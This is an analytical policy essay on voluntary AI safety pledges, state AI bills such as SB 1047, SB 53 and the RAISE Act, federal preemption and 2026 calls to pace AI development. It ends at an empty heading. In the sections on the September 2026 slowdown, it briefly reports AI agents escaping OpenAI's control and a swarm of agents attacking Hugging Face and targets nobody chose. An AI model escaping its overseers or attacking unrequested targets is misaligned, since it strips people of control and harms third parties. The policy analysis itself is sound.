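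Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and one of the signatories, called the Accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A better argument for the Accord is that six rivals accepted the principle of outside audits on the same day, so none of them can now call audits unreasonable in themselves. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so.

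The promise of audits means more from some signatories than from others. It required little new from Anthropic, whose work METR was already reviewing, or from any company that the Illinois audit law covers.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added the dates that the Accord lacked, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committees is the least firm, as the White House said that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

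Journalists and campaigners can now ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, which they couldn't usefully do in October. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, the companies write their own minimum standards, and a company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty.

### What people said about the Paris Call

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had "nothing against anything in the statement", but he thought it would fail without regulators to follow it up, because earlier voluntary promises had failed.

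Absences weakened it as well. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed.

Safety groups were divided. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, and SaferAI were among the non-profits that signed, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). They could reasonably see the Call as groundwork for regulation, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to build a public store of testing methods, both of which a regulator would need. The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That commitment requires little of developers today but would matter a good deal if governments wrote demanding standards.

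### Did the critics want more each time?

Someone at one of these companies could easily see a pattern of escalation. The companies signed in 2023 and critics wanted more, and the same happened after Seoul, the Accord and Paris.

The dates don't support this for the critics whose earlier demands are known. In a letter in March 2023, four months before the first pledge, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, dedicated AI regulators, an auditing and certification system, and legal liability for harm. In May, Marcus asked the Senate for a new agency and independent safety reviews. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government license the most powerful models, which is more than any company has since promised in these texts.

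In February 2025 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, said that governments should have turned the earlier summits' voluntary commitments into requirements (Olson, *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*). In September 2025 CeSIA helped launch an appeal for governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Paris Call has neither the limits nor the enforcement. So Marcus, Tegmark and CeSIA were all restating demands that the pledges hadn't met. Whether Weatherall, Jarovsky and Martin-Bariteau were doing the same is unknown, because their reported comments don't show what they had asked for earlier.

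The companies also made these promises to governments, so they were not concessions to critics who had wanted a law. The White House did ask for its pledges, and nine weeks after the signing it asked the companies when they would fulfill them. Even that is hard to call an escalation, since the question added very little to what they had promised.

### Do voluntary pledges delay law or prepare it?

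Critics worry more that the pledges will prevent legislation than that companies will break them. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the theory behind this concern in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Getting a law passed takes time and money, so an industry can prevent one by volunteering just enough that its supporters no longer find the remaining gain worth the effort.

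Suppose a law requiring audits would leave Open Record's supporters 6 points better off and Larkfield, the invented developer, 5 points worse off. A campaign for the law would succeed but take 4 points from the supporters, leaving them 2 ahead, so they would campaign. Now Larkfield volunteers to publish its tests, which leaves it 1 point worse off and the supporters 3 better off. The law would add only 3 more points for the supporters, less than the 4 they would lose by campaigning, so they drop it. Larkfield loses 1 point instead of 5, and the supporters gain 3 instead of 2. In this theory, a pledge that prevents a law can leave both sides better off.

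The result depends on whether Larkfield keeps its pledge. If it keeps half of it, about the average in the 2025 scoring study, the supporters get only 1.5 and would have done better to campaign. But they will know this only if they can find out what Larkfield has done. A pledge without public reporting can therefore delay a law even when the pledge isn't worth the delay.

A pledge can also make a law easier to win, because it gives lawmakers a draft and makes it harder for companies to claim that the rules are unworkable. If Larkfield's pledge reduces the effort needed for the campaign from 4 to 2, the supporters will campaign even though Larkfield has fully kept its word.

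Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested one part of the theory on US data on toxic chemical emissions. Firms cut emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies volunteer more when regulation looks more likely. The timing of the AI pledges fits this loosely. The first came four months after the pause letter, and the Accord came two weeks after company heads called for a slowdown. However, four pledges are too few to test the theory, and governments choose summit dates for their own reasons.

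American advocates, at least, kept seeking legislation after the first White House pledges, as Encode did with its campaigns for the California, New York and Illinois laws. At the Seoul summit, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and within two years California required the largest developers to do so. The pledge seems to have helped lead to the law, though most of the companies had already written such frameworks, and legislators could have copied them without a summit.

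Washington's record looks more like delay. The first pledges were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later Congress had passed no law to replace them. The pledges may not be the reason, since the Trump administration was hostile to new AI rules before the Accord existed. But officials have used the new arrangements to turn down other proposals. The United States declined to join a statement supporting France's proposal for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share incident reports. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), an American official criticised the plan as vague and potentially bureaucratic, and pointed instead to the task force that now oversees the Accord.

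## What did AI companies ask for after lawmakers softened safety bills?

California's legislators rewrote two AI safety bills to satisfy critics, one in 2024 and one in 2025, and New York did much the same with a third. In these cases the side that wanted more safety made concessions, so any escalation would have come from the companies.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the first bill, SB 1047, and its sponsors included Encode and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. They would have sent their plans to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the state could have sued developers whose plans fell short.

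### What the companies objected to

Anthropic (2024) raised the most detailed objections, in a letter of 23 July. It mainly objected that the state could punish a company for an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong, when nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own scaling policy, and found it full of ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company wanted developers to publish plans of their own design, with penalties only for lying about them or ignoring them, or for an imminent catastrophe. If a bad plan led to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic said it would support the bill if lawmakers made all its amendments, and might support it if they made only some.

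Other companies said much less about what would satisfy them. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reports that in June Meta told Governor Newsom's staff the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. Meta argued that making developers liable for harms they couldn't prevent would discourage them from releasing models openly, for anyone to adapt. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Google wrote that the bill would hold back innovation without doing much about known risks.

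The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August. It objected that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and that the bill could cover a start-up that modified someone else's large model, however little the start-up spent. It also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with trade between states. But it said that parties acting in good faith could resolve its legal concerns.

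On 15 August a committee passed the bill with amendments that met several of these objections.

| Objection | Raised by | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for false statements | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Replaced by civil penalties |
| A new regulator | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Dropped, though an existing state agency took over some of its powers |
| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic | Only for an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
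| Start-ups that modify large models are covered | Andreessen Horowitz | Exempt if the modification costs under $10 million |
| Liability for what others do with a model | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Kept, with a softer standard of "reasonable care" |
| The duty to be able to shut a model down | Andreessen Horowitz | Kept |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Anthropic | Kept |
| A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Anthropic | Kept |

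### Who changed position

Anthropic and OpenAI both stated their positions on the amended bill on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain of this and did not use the word "support". This was roughly what its July letter had led people to expect, since lawmakers had made about half the changes it requested. Anthropic also said the bill's backers had created much of the opposition by ignoring the burden on companies until very late.

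OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because their risks concern national security and a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies down. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is a little unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies policing weapons risks. But it proposed no changes, and California could satisfy its objection to state regulation only by dropping the bill.

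Meta declined to discuss the amendments to SB 1047. A week earlier, its state policy manager had called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Google also remained opposed.

Trade groups explained more openly why the amendments hadn't changed their position. NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made the amendments "in good faith", but still asked for a veto because the bill regulated the building of models rather than their misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. On 12 September, NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, also asked Newsom for a veto.

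NetChoice and its partners also objected to the amendments themselves. They complained that a state agency could now revise which models the law covered. Anthropic had asked for something similar in July, when it suggested letting the same agency raise the threshold so that the law would cover fewer models. NetChoice and its partners also complained that lawmakers had reduced a planned public computing cluster to a feasibility study. In the 2024 record, these two complaints come closest to changing demands after lawmakers made concessions, although the groups' main objection hadn't changed.

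Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI thought the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. He had a point, since the changes followed Anthropic's list more closely than anyone else's.

Support for the bill didn't divide neatly by size or wealth. Elon Musk backed it, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters, also lists his company xAI as a supporter. Opponents had called the bill a plot by the biggest AI companies to shut out rivals, which is hard to believe because Google, Meta and OpenAI were all trying to stop it.

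### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports his argument that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

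Neither the companies nor the bill's sponsors had asked for a law that covered smaller models. Opponents had complained that the bill covered too much, and Wiener had exempted cheap modifications to reassure them. That exemption left more models outside the bill, which Governor Newsom then vetoed on the grounds that it didn't cover smaller models. Astral Codex Ten considers this reason a pretext and points to wealthy donors who lobbied against the bill, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. The blog offers no direct evidence of Newsom's motive, but its doubts are fair, because he later signed a bill that covered only large models.

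Google thanked Newsom for the veto and Meta said it was pleased, according to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. Meta added that it supported "responsible AI regulations" without naming any.

### The smaller bills

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise him on what to do instead, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The new bill left out the shutdown duty, the identity checks and the liability rule. Its requirements are mostly about disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and not mislead the public.

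Wiener's allies then gave up more to get SB 53 passed. Besides the cut in penalties, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the loss of independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The annual revenue at which the full duties apply rose from $100 million to $500 million. The bill dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. It let developers send a state office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. It also stopped Californian cities and counties from making their own rules for the models it covers.

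Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, praising its use of disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", but said it would still prefer a federal law. The bill met many of the requests Anthropic had made about its predecessor, SB 1047, in July 2024. It lets companies choose what goes in their safety frameworks, gives them 15 days to report most incidents, and excludes contractors from its whistleblower protections.

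However, the 2025 bill, SB 53, is weaker than the deal that Anthropic, the friendliest large developer, had offered to support in 2024. Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal, and warned that without stronger incentives a company could publish a weak plan and suffer only "public disapproval". SB 53 fines developers for breaking their frameworks but not for writing weak ones.

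The lawmakers' changes softened the opposition modestly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which had both signed the NetChoice letter, opposed SB 53 as well. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had called the earlier bill beyond repair, opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups hadn't yet had time to react to the last changes. OpenAI kept arguing for nationwide rules, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the company asked Newsom to treat it as complying with California's requirements because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code.

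New York's RAISE Act was also softened. Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* describes an early version that required annual outside audits and barred developers from releasing models that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the audit requirement and the release rule and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, though New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

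### Asking Congress to stop the states

While California and New York were narrowing their bills, the industry's allies in Washington were trying to stop states from passing such laws at all. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a budget bill, without federal safety rules to replace them. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote in support of the ban on behalf of hundreds of businesses, and in June lobbyists for Google and Meta were reportedly urging senators to pass it. Amodei publicly opposed it and proposed a federal transparency requirement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

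After that defeat, advocates of preemption began to offer something in return. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a draft law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would bar new state AI laws for three years in only four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. In exchange, large developers would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce severe risks, and the makers of popular chatbots would have to publish how they intend the chatbots to behave. These duties would be permanent. Ball thought they were a small burden in exchange for three years without new state rules, since many developers already wrote such documents.

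In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a trade whose federal rules went further than Ball's, but Congress had not passed it by the time of the White House Accord that September.

Supporters of preemption therefore went from offering nothing in return in 2025 to offering a fairly full set of federal rules a year later. Bargaining theory would predict a better offer after a 99-to-1 defeat. This might also be the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request they expect to be refused so that a smaller one seems reasonable. But different people made these offers, and the backers of the ten-year ban seem to have actually wanted it.

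Advocates had anticipated the second kind of offer. In June 2025, before the Senate vote, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a weak federal standard that overrides the states would be as harmful as no regulation. They compared it to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, although campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology. They singled out Amodei's transparency proposal as the reasonable-sounding version of this danger. Critics judged each offer by what it would stop the states from doing, which explains why developers who moved towards advocates on federal rules got little thanks.

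The industry backed its lobbying with political spending. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, started in August 2025, in the last weeks of the fight over SB 53. Meta set up its own political committees that summer. In November, while Hochul was still negotiating the changes that would make the RAISE Act acceptable to OpenAI, Leading the Future announced its first target, Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. A legislator who saw this would conclude that softening a bill might win a company's statement of support, but wouldn't protect its author at the next election. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which opposes preemption, put some money on the side of such legislators.

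### The developers' case

Developers have two serious reasons for wanting one national law, and neither depends on bad faith.

The first complaint is that state laws can conflict. Reason describes what would happen if three bills from 2025 all passed. California would have private bodies certify models, Rhode Island would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who never used the product, and New York would enforce a standard of "reasonableness". Fifty states could produce fifty different sets of rules, and small companies would struggle most with the legal work. But the three bills don't contradict one another, so a developer could obey all of them, at some expense. The laws that have passed since are also much more alike than those bills, and SB 53 applies its full duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also lets a state office designate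 federal rules that companies can follow instead, which answers part of the complaint about duplication.

The second reason is that the next law may go further. Developers have been partly right about this, since Illinois made audits compulsory the year after California dropped them from SB 53. Encode was only restating an old demand, but companies now have to hire auditors. California lawmakers couldn't have promised that Illinois wouldn't act, and only a federal law with preemption could bind every state. It is reasonable for developers to ask for such a promise, though making it believable is a separate problem.

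The same reasoning should make developers willing to accept federal rules with some force in exchange for preemption of state laws. A ten-year ban on state AI regulation without such rules would have protected developers from escalating demands by giving safety advocates nothing.

### Which companies escalated?

In August 2024, several companies still wanted SB 1047 stopped after it was amended, but they were only repeating an earlier demand. The veto in September was a concession that met that demand in full, so what they asked for next is the test of whether their demands escalated.

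| Party | Position on SB 1047 | Was it satisfied? | Later demand | Escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended | About half, then more in SB 53 | A federal transparency law; endorsed SB 53 | No |
| OpenAI | Veto, and federal rules instead | Veto yes, federal rules no | A national approach with voluntary rules | Partly |
| Meta and Google | Veto | Yes | The ten-year ban, according to press reports | Yes, if the reports are right |
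| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, with a list of flaws | Yes, by the veto | One national approach, through its founders' fund | Yes |
| xAI | Supported the bill | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic asked for less as lawmakers made more concessions. Its record up to 2025 is the best evidence in this dispute that one side's concessions can lead the other to concede too. A leaked draft of a 2026 federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws, complicates that conclusion.

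OpenAI is the hardest to classify. It had already argued in its 2024 letter that only the federal government should regulate the most capable models, so asking for that again is a restatement. But in the same letter it accepted that states had a role in matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, which the ten-year ban would largely have removed. Reason lists OpenAI among the supporters of a consistent national strategy, but that doesn't establish that it wanted the ban itself. OpenAI had also asked for "a clear federal framework", and by mid-2025, according to Brennan and colleagues, it was proposing that any federal requirements be voluntary. That is a large retreat from 2023, when Altman suggested licensing, but it isn't an escalation under the rule, because Congress never gave OpenAI the framework it had asked for.

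Meta and Google first asked a governor to stop one bill, then, if press reports are accurate, asked Congress to stop nearly all such bills for a decade. Andreessen Horowitz is a similar case, though it had already hinted in its 2024 constitutional argument against a single bill that it thought states should not regulate AI development.

These companies could appeal to the exception for new facts, since hundreds of AI bills were pending in state legislatures by the spring of 2025. That fact is specific and relevant to the demand, but it isn't very new. California's legislature alone had considered about 50 AI bills in 2024, and OpenAI was already warning of a patchwork of state laws that August.

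One objection to this result is that the people who conceded weren't the ones who suffered from the next demand. Newsom vetoed the bill against its sponsors' wishes, and the companies asked Congress, not California, for a ban. Encode would be wrong to say that the companies took its concession and asked for more, because the concession was the governor's.

### Two lessons from the same defeat

Some advocates reacted to the veto of SB 1047 by threatening a harsher bill. They said SB 1047 was a light bill designed by moderates friendly to Silicon Valley, and that people who disliked the whole industry would write the next one. The podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about catastrophe should join unions, actors and anti-disinformation campaigners behind one enormous bill. Ball urged them to break SB 1047 into pieces and pursue audits, whistleblower protection or transparency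 one at a time. The sponsors did roughly what Ball suggested and asked for less after the veto. The threatened alliance never produced a larger Californian bill.

By 2026 one advocate was comparing the safety movement to Neville Chamberlain. The advocate argued that SB 1047 was the kind of reasonable proposal moderates had recommended over a pause, yet the companies fought it as hard as they would have fought anything. In the advocate's view, the companies had offered assurances to win concessions and had never meant to bargain, so the movement should stop scaling back its requests and work to make a pause politically thinkable.

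The record supports only part of the advocate's argument. Most of the companies that opposed the amended bill had not promised to support it. Meta had called the bill nearly unfixable before the amendments came out. Anthropic, the only large developer known to have named its terms, moved about as far towards lawmakers as they had moved towards it. Wiener's concessions were also meant for members of the Assembly, who passed the bill by more than three to one. But the advocate is right that softening the bill did not end opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI or the investors, and that its supporters would have lost little with them by leaving it unchanged.

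Another advocate drew the opposite lesson, that opponents can easily attack someone who says "I want a pause, but I'm willing to negotiate," while a request for basic reporting is hard to argue against and can pass. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 this way, as a measure that turned the companies' own voluntary promises into law. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and New York followed within three months of Newsom's signature.

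That sequence isn't a clean test either. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 had the backing of experts the governor had chosen himself, and he may have wanted to sign an AI safety law after being criticized for his veto. Illinois then passed an audit requirement, so at least one state would accept more than modest disclosure. Audits were one of the main things Wiener gave up in 2025, perhaps a year too early.

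## What happened when AI company heads agreed to slow down?

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed, within hours of one another, that AI development should slow down. Advocates had wanted a statement like this since the pause letter of 2023. If concessions make people ask for more, critics who had spoken before that day should have made bigger demands afterwards.

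This episode is the closest in the dispute to a natural experiment, but other things changed that month too. OpenAI and outside researchers had just reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control several times, in addition to attacking Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned, saying the company was gambling with people's lives. Anyone who asked for more in late September may have been reacting to that news rather than to the company heads' agreement to slow down.

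### The employees' letter

Anthropic had moved towards the idea in June. In a passage that the Internet Governance Project quotes, the company wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily ...". It added that without global coordination, companies would keep making such decisions under competitive pressure. The campaign group ControlAI replied with *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It accused OpenAI of using the same technique for years, by giving worried people a statement to point to in 2023 and warning a different audience in 2025 that regulation would make America lose its lead over China.

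At the end of July, employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked Washington to back international work on the technical methods and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country would slow down alone.

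The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later, when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Senior staff were more likely to sign. Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Dean Ball, who had drafted a preemption law a year earlier and now worked at OpenAI. Almost nobody from xAI signed.

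Mowshowitz credits the letter's careful wording for this turnout. A person could sign without believing that a slowdown was needed now or that AI might kill everyone, and the letter used "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it at once, which required nothing of them because the letter's only request was to the government. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

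### Amodei's three steps

In early September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace AI until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, tied the request to new reports about OpenAI's agents. Days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, and his posts about resigning drew responses from lawmakers of both parties.

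Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, possibly doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

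He then proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they work.
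3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He defended his earlier refusals by arguing that in 2023 nobody could say what they would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He argued that current models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

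His explanation meets the standard for new facts fairly well. The Hugging Face attack was specific and recent, and it bears directly on how fast to build more capable agents. But it also means that, by his own account, advocates hadn't persuaded him. People who had asked for a slowdown since 2023 could reasonably feel that events had proved them right, and they had little reason to give him anything in return.

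### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that he also told Fortune OpenAI would delay going public until 2027, citing safety concerns. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that companies review one another's models, but he didn't commit xAI to outside evaluators, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details unfinished. Only OpenAI and Anthropic made definite promises, which were to allow inspection, and none of the four companies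 gave a figure for how much it would slow down.

The second and third steps depended on governments, which were less interested. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because China would catch up. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. China's foreign ministry called the warnings fearmongering, and Beijing likened them to a Cold War playbook.

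Amodei had given Beijing some reason to be wary. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. He was asking China to slow down alongside a country he wanted to keep ahead of it. A Chinese official who favoured cooperation on AI safety would have had trouble recommending those terms.

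Two weeks later, the same company heads signed the White House Accord, which does not address pacing. Companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

### The first answers

When the company heads agreed to slow down, Senator Bernie Sanders said, "That's a start, but it's not enough." That month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed federal rules. Sanders argued that a driver racing towards a cliff has to brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

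Two days after the essay, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people should believe the industry's leaders about the danger but ignore them about the remedy. She asked for strict regulation that covers harm already done, without hurting open-source models or protecting the biggest companies. The group also described the company heads as calling for a "pause", which Amodei had expressly ruled out.

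Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought him the wrong person to set the pace. He argued that each proposal would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. The law requires banks to accept resident supervisors, whereas a company that invites its own evaluators can hire them away or send them home. Karpf wanted the government to enforce rules, and said the Federal Trade Commission could already be holding companies liable for harm. He also observed that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

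Karpf was less fair when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and he defended voluntary standards as something to do "in parallel" because laws take time. But Karpf's suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic controlled the part that could start without a law.

The essay contained little that PauseAI and MIRI, which had both wanted a halt for years, could accept. At its February march in London, PauseAI (2026) had demanded that company heads publicly back a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. In September three company heads publicly backed slowing down instead. A few days after the essay, protesters in San Francisco walked from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's and on to city hall, asking for a pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția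 este pe masă"*. PauseAI repeated its call for a pause at its November march.

Other critics thought Amodei had conceded far too much. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) granted that AI carries real risks but objected to governments setting the speed of innovation. It cited GPT-2, which OpenAI partly withheld in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of fake news and spam. It argued that because researchers had since built far stronger systems without civilisation collapsing, people should demand evidence for the next alarm. That is sensible advice, but the Hugging Face attack is a kind of evidence that nobody had in 2019. The Blaze also worried that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than newcomers could. Fight for the Future, which disagrees with The Blaze on most issues, had made the same complaint.

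### The bill that Anthropic's lobbyists carried

In October, critics turned from Amodei's essay to Anthropic's lobbying after a draft federal bill leaked that didn't match the essay. Charlie Bullock, who directs policy at the legal research group LawAI, summarized the bill at the end of November (Common Dreams, 2026). He said it would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. He also said it was the only federal bill Anthropic had ever supported.

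Under the draft's blocking rule, a regulator could act only against imminent harm. It couldn't stop a company from training a model with poor safeguards, or from using that model internally to build the next one, unless it could show that a disaster was close. In September, Amodei had worried about where such systems would be in 6 to 12 months, so the draft would have left the government unable to act on the danger he described. In June, he had asked for the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, without limiting that power to imminent harms.

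When the advocate Nathan Calvin raised the draft in October, Amodei pointed to Anthropic's wider record. He thought holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was a real loss, but it didn't affect what the bill would do. Bullock understood Anthropic's position to be that the draft had been a mistake and that the company's leaders had wanted something stronger. He didn't find this plausible, and thought everything about Anthropic's lobbying fitted a company that wants as little oversight as possible.

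A less damning explanation is that lobbyists write what they think Congress will pass, while a chief executive writes what he would like. That would explain a weak draft, but it doesn't so easily explain preemption, which Amodei had publicly fought the year before.

The draft doesn't count as an escalation under the rule. Anthropic had asked Congress for a federal transparency law in 2025 and Congress had not passed one, so the company was still bargaining over an unmet request. But it had moved away from the advocates' position a few weeks after its chief executive had moved towards it, and the advocates noticed the lobbying more than his essay.

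### Five principles and a delay

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was largely about law. He set out five things that any federal bill should contain:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a leading model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test the models. The government can block releases, training and internal use when the risk to the public is unacceptable.
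- Every leading company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access.
- A speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they go on to more capable models.

The speed limit is the newest of these. Amodei describes a range that runs from AI helping engineers tidy their code to AI building its own successor with no human involved. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt the far end. To draw a line between the two ends, he proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the period.

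The essay departed from the October draft on the role of the states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei saying that federal rules should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, obeying the new rules wouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who has harshly criticized Anthropic, strongly agreed with both positions.

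Anthropic separately postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. For 14 days, it won't use any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety and security work. Amodei calls this rule an experiment. Dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security teams and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

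### How much time the steps would buy

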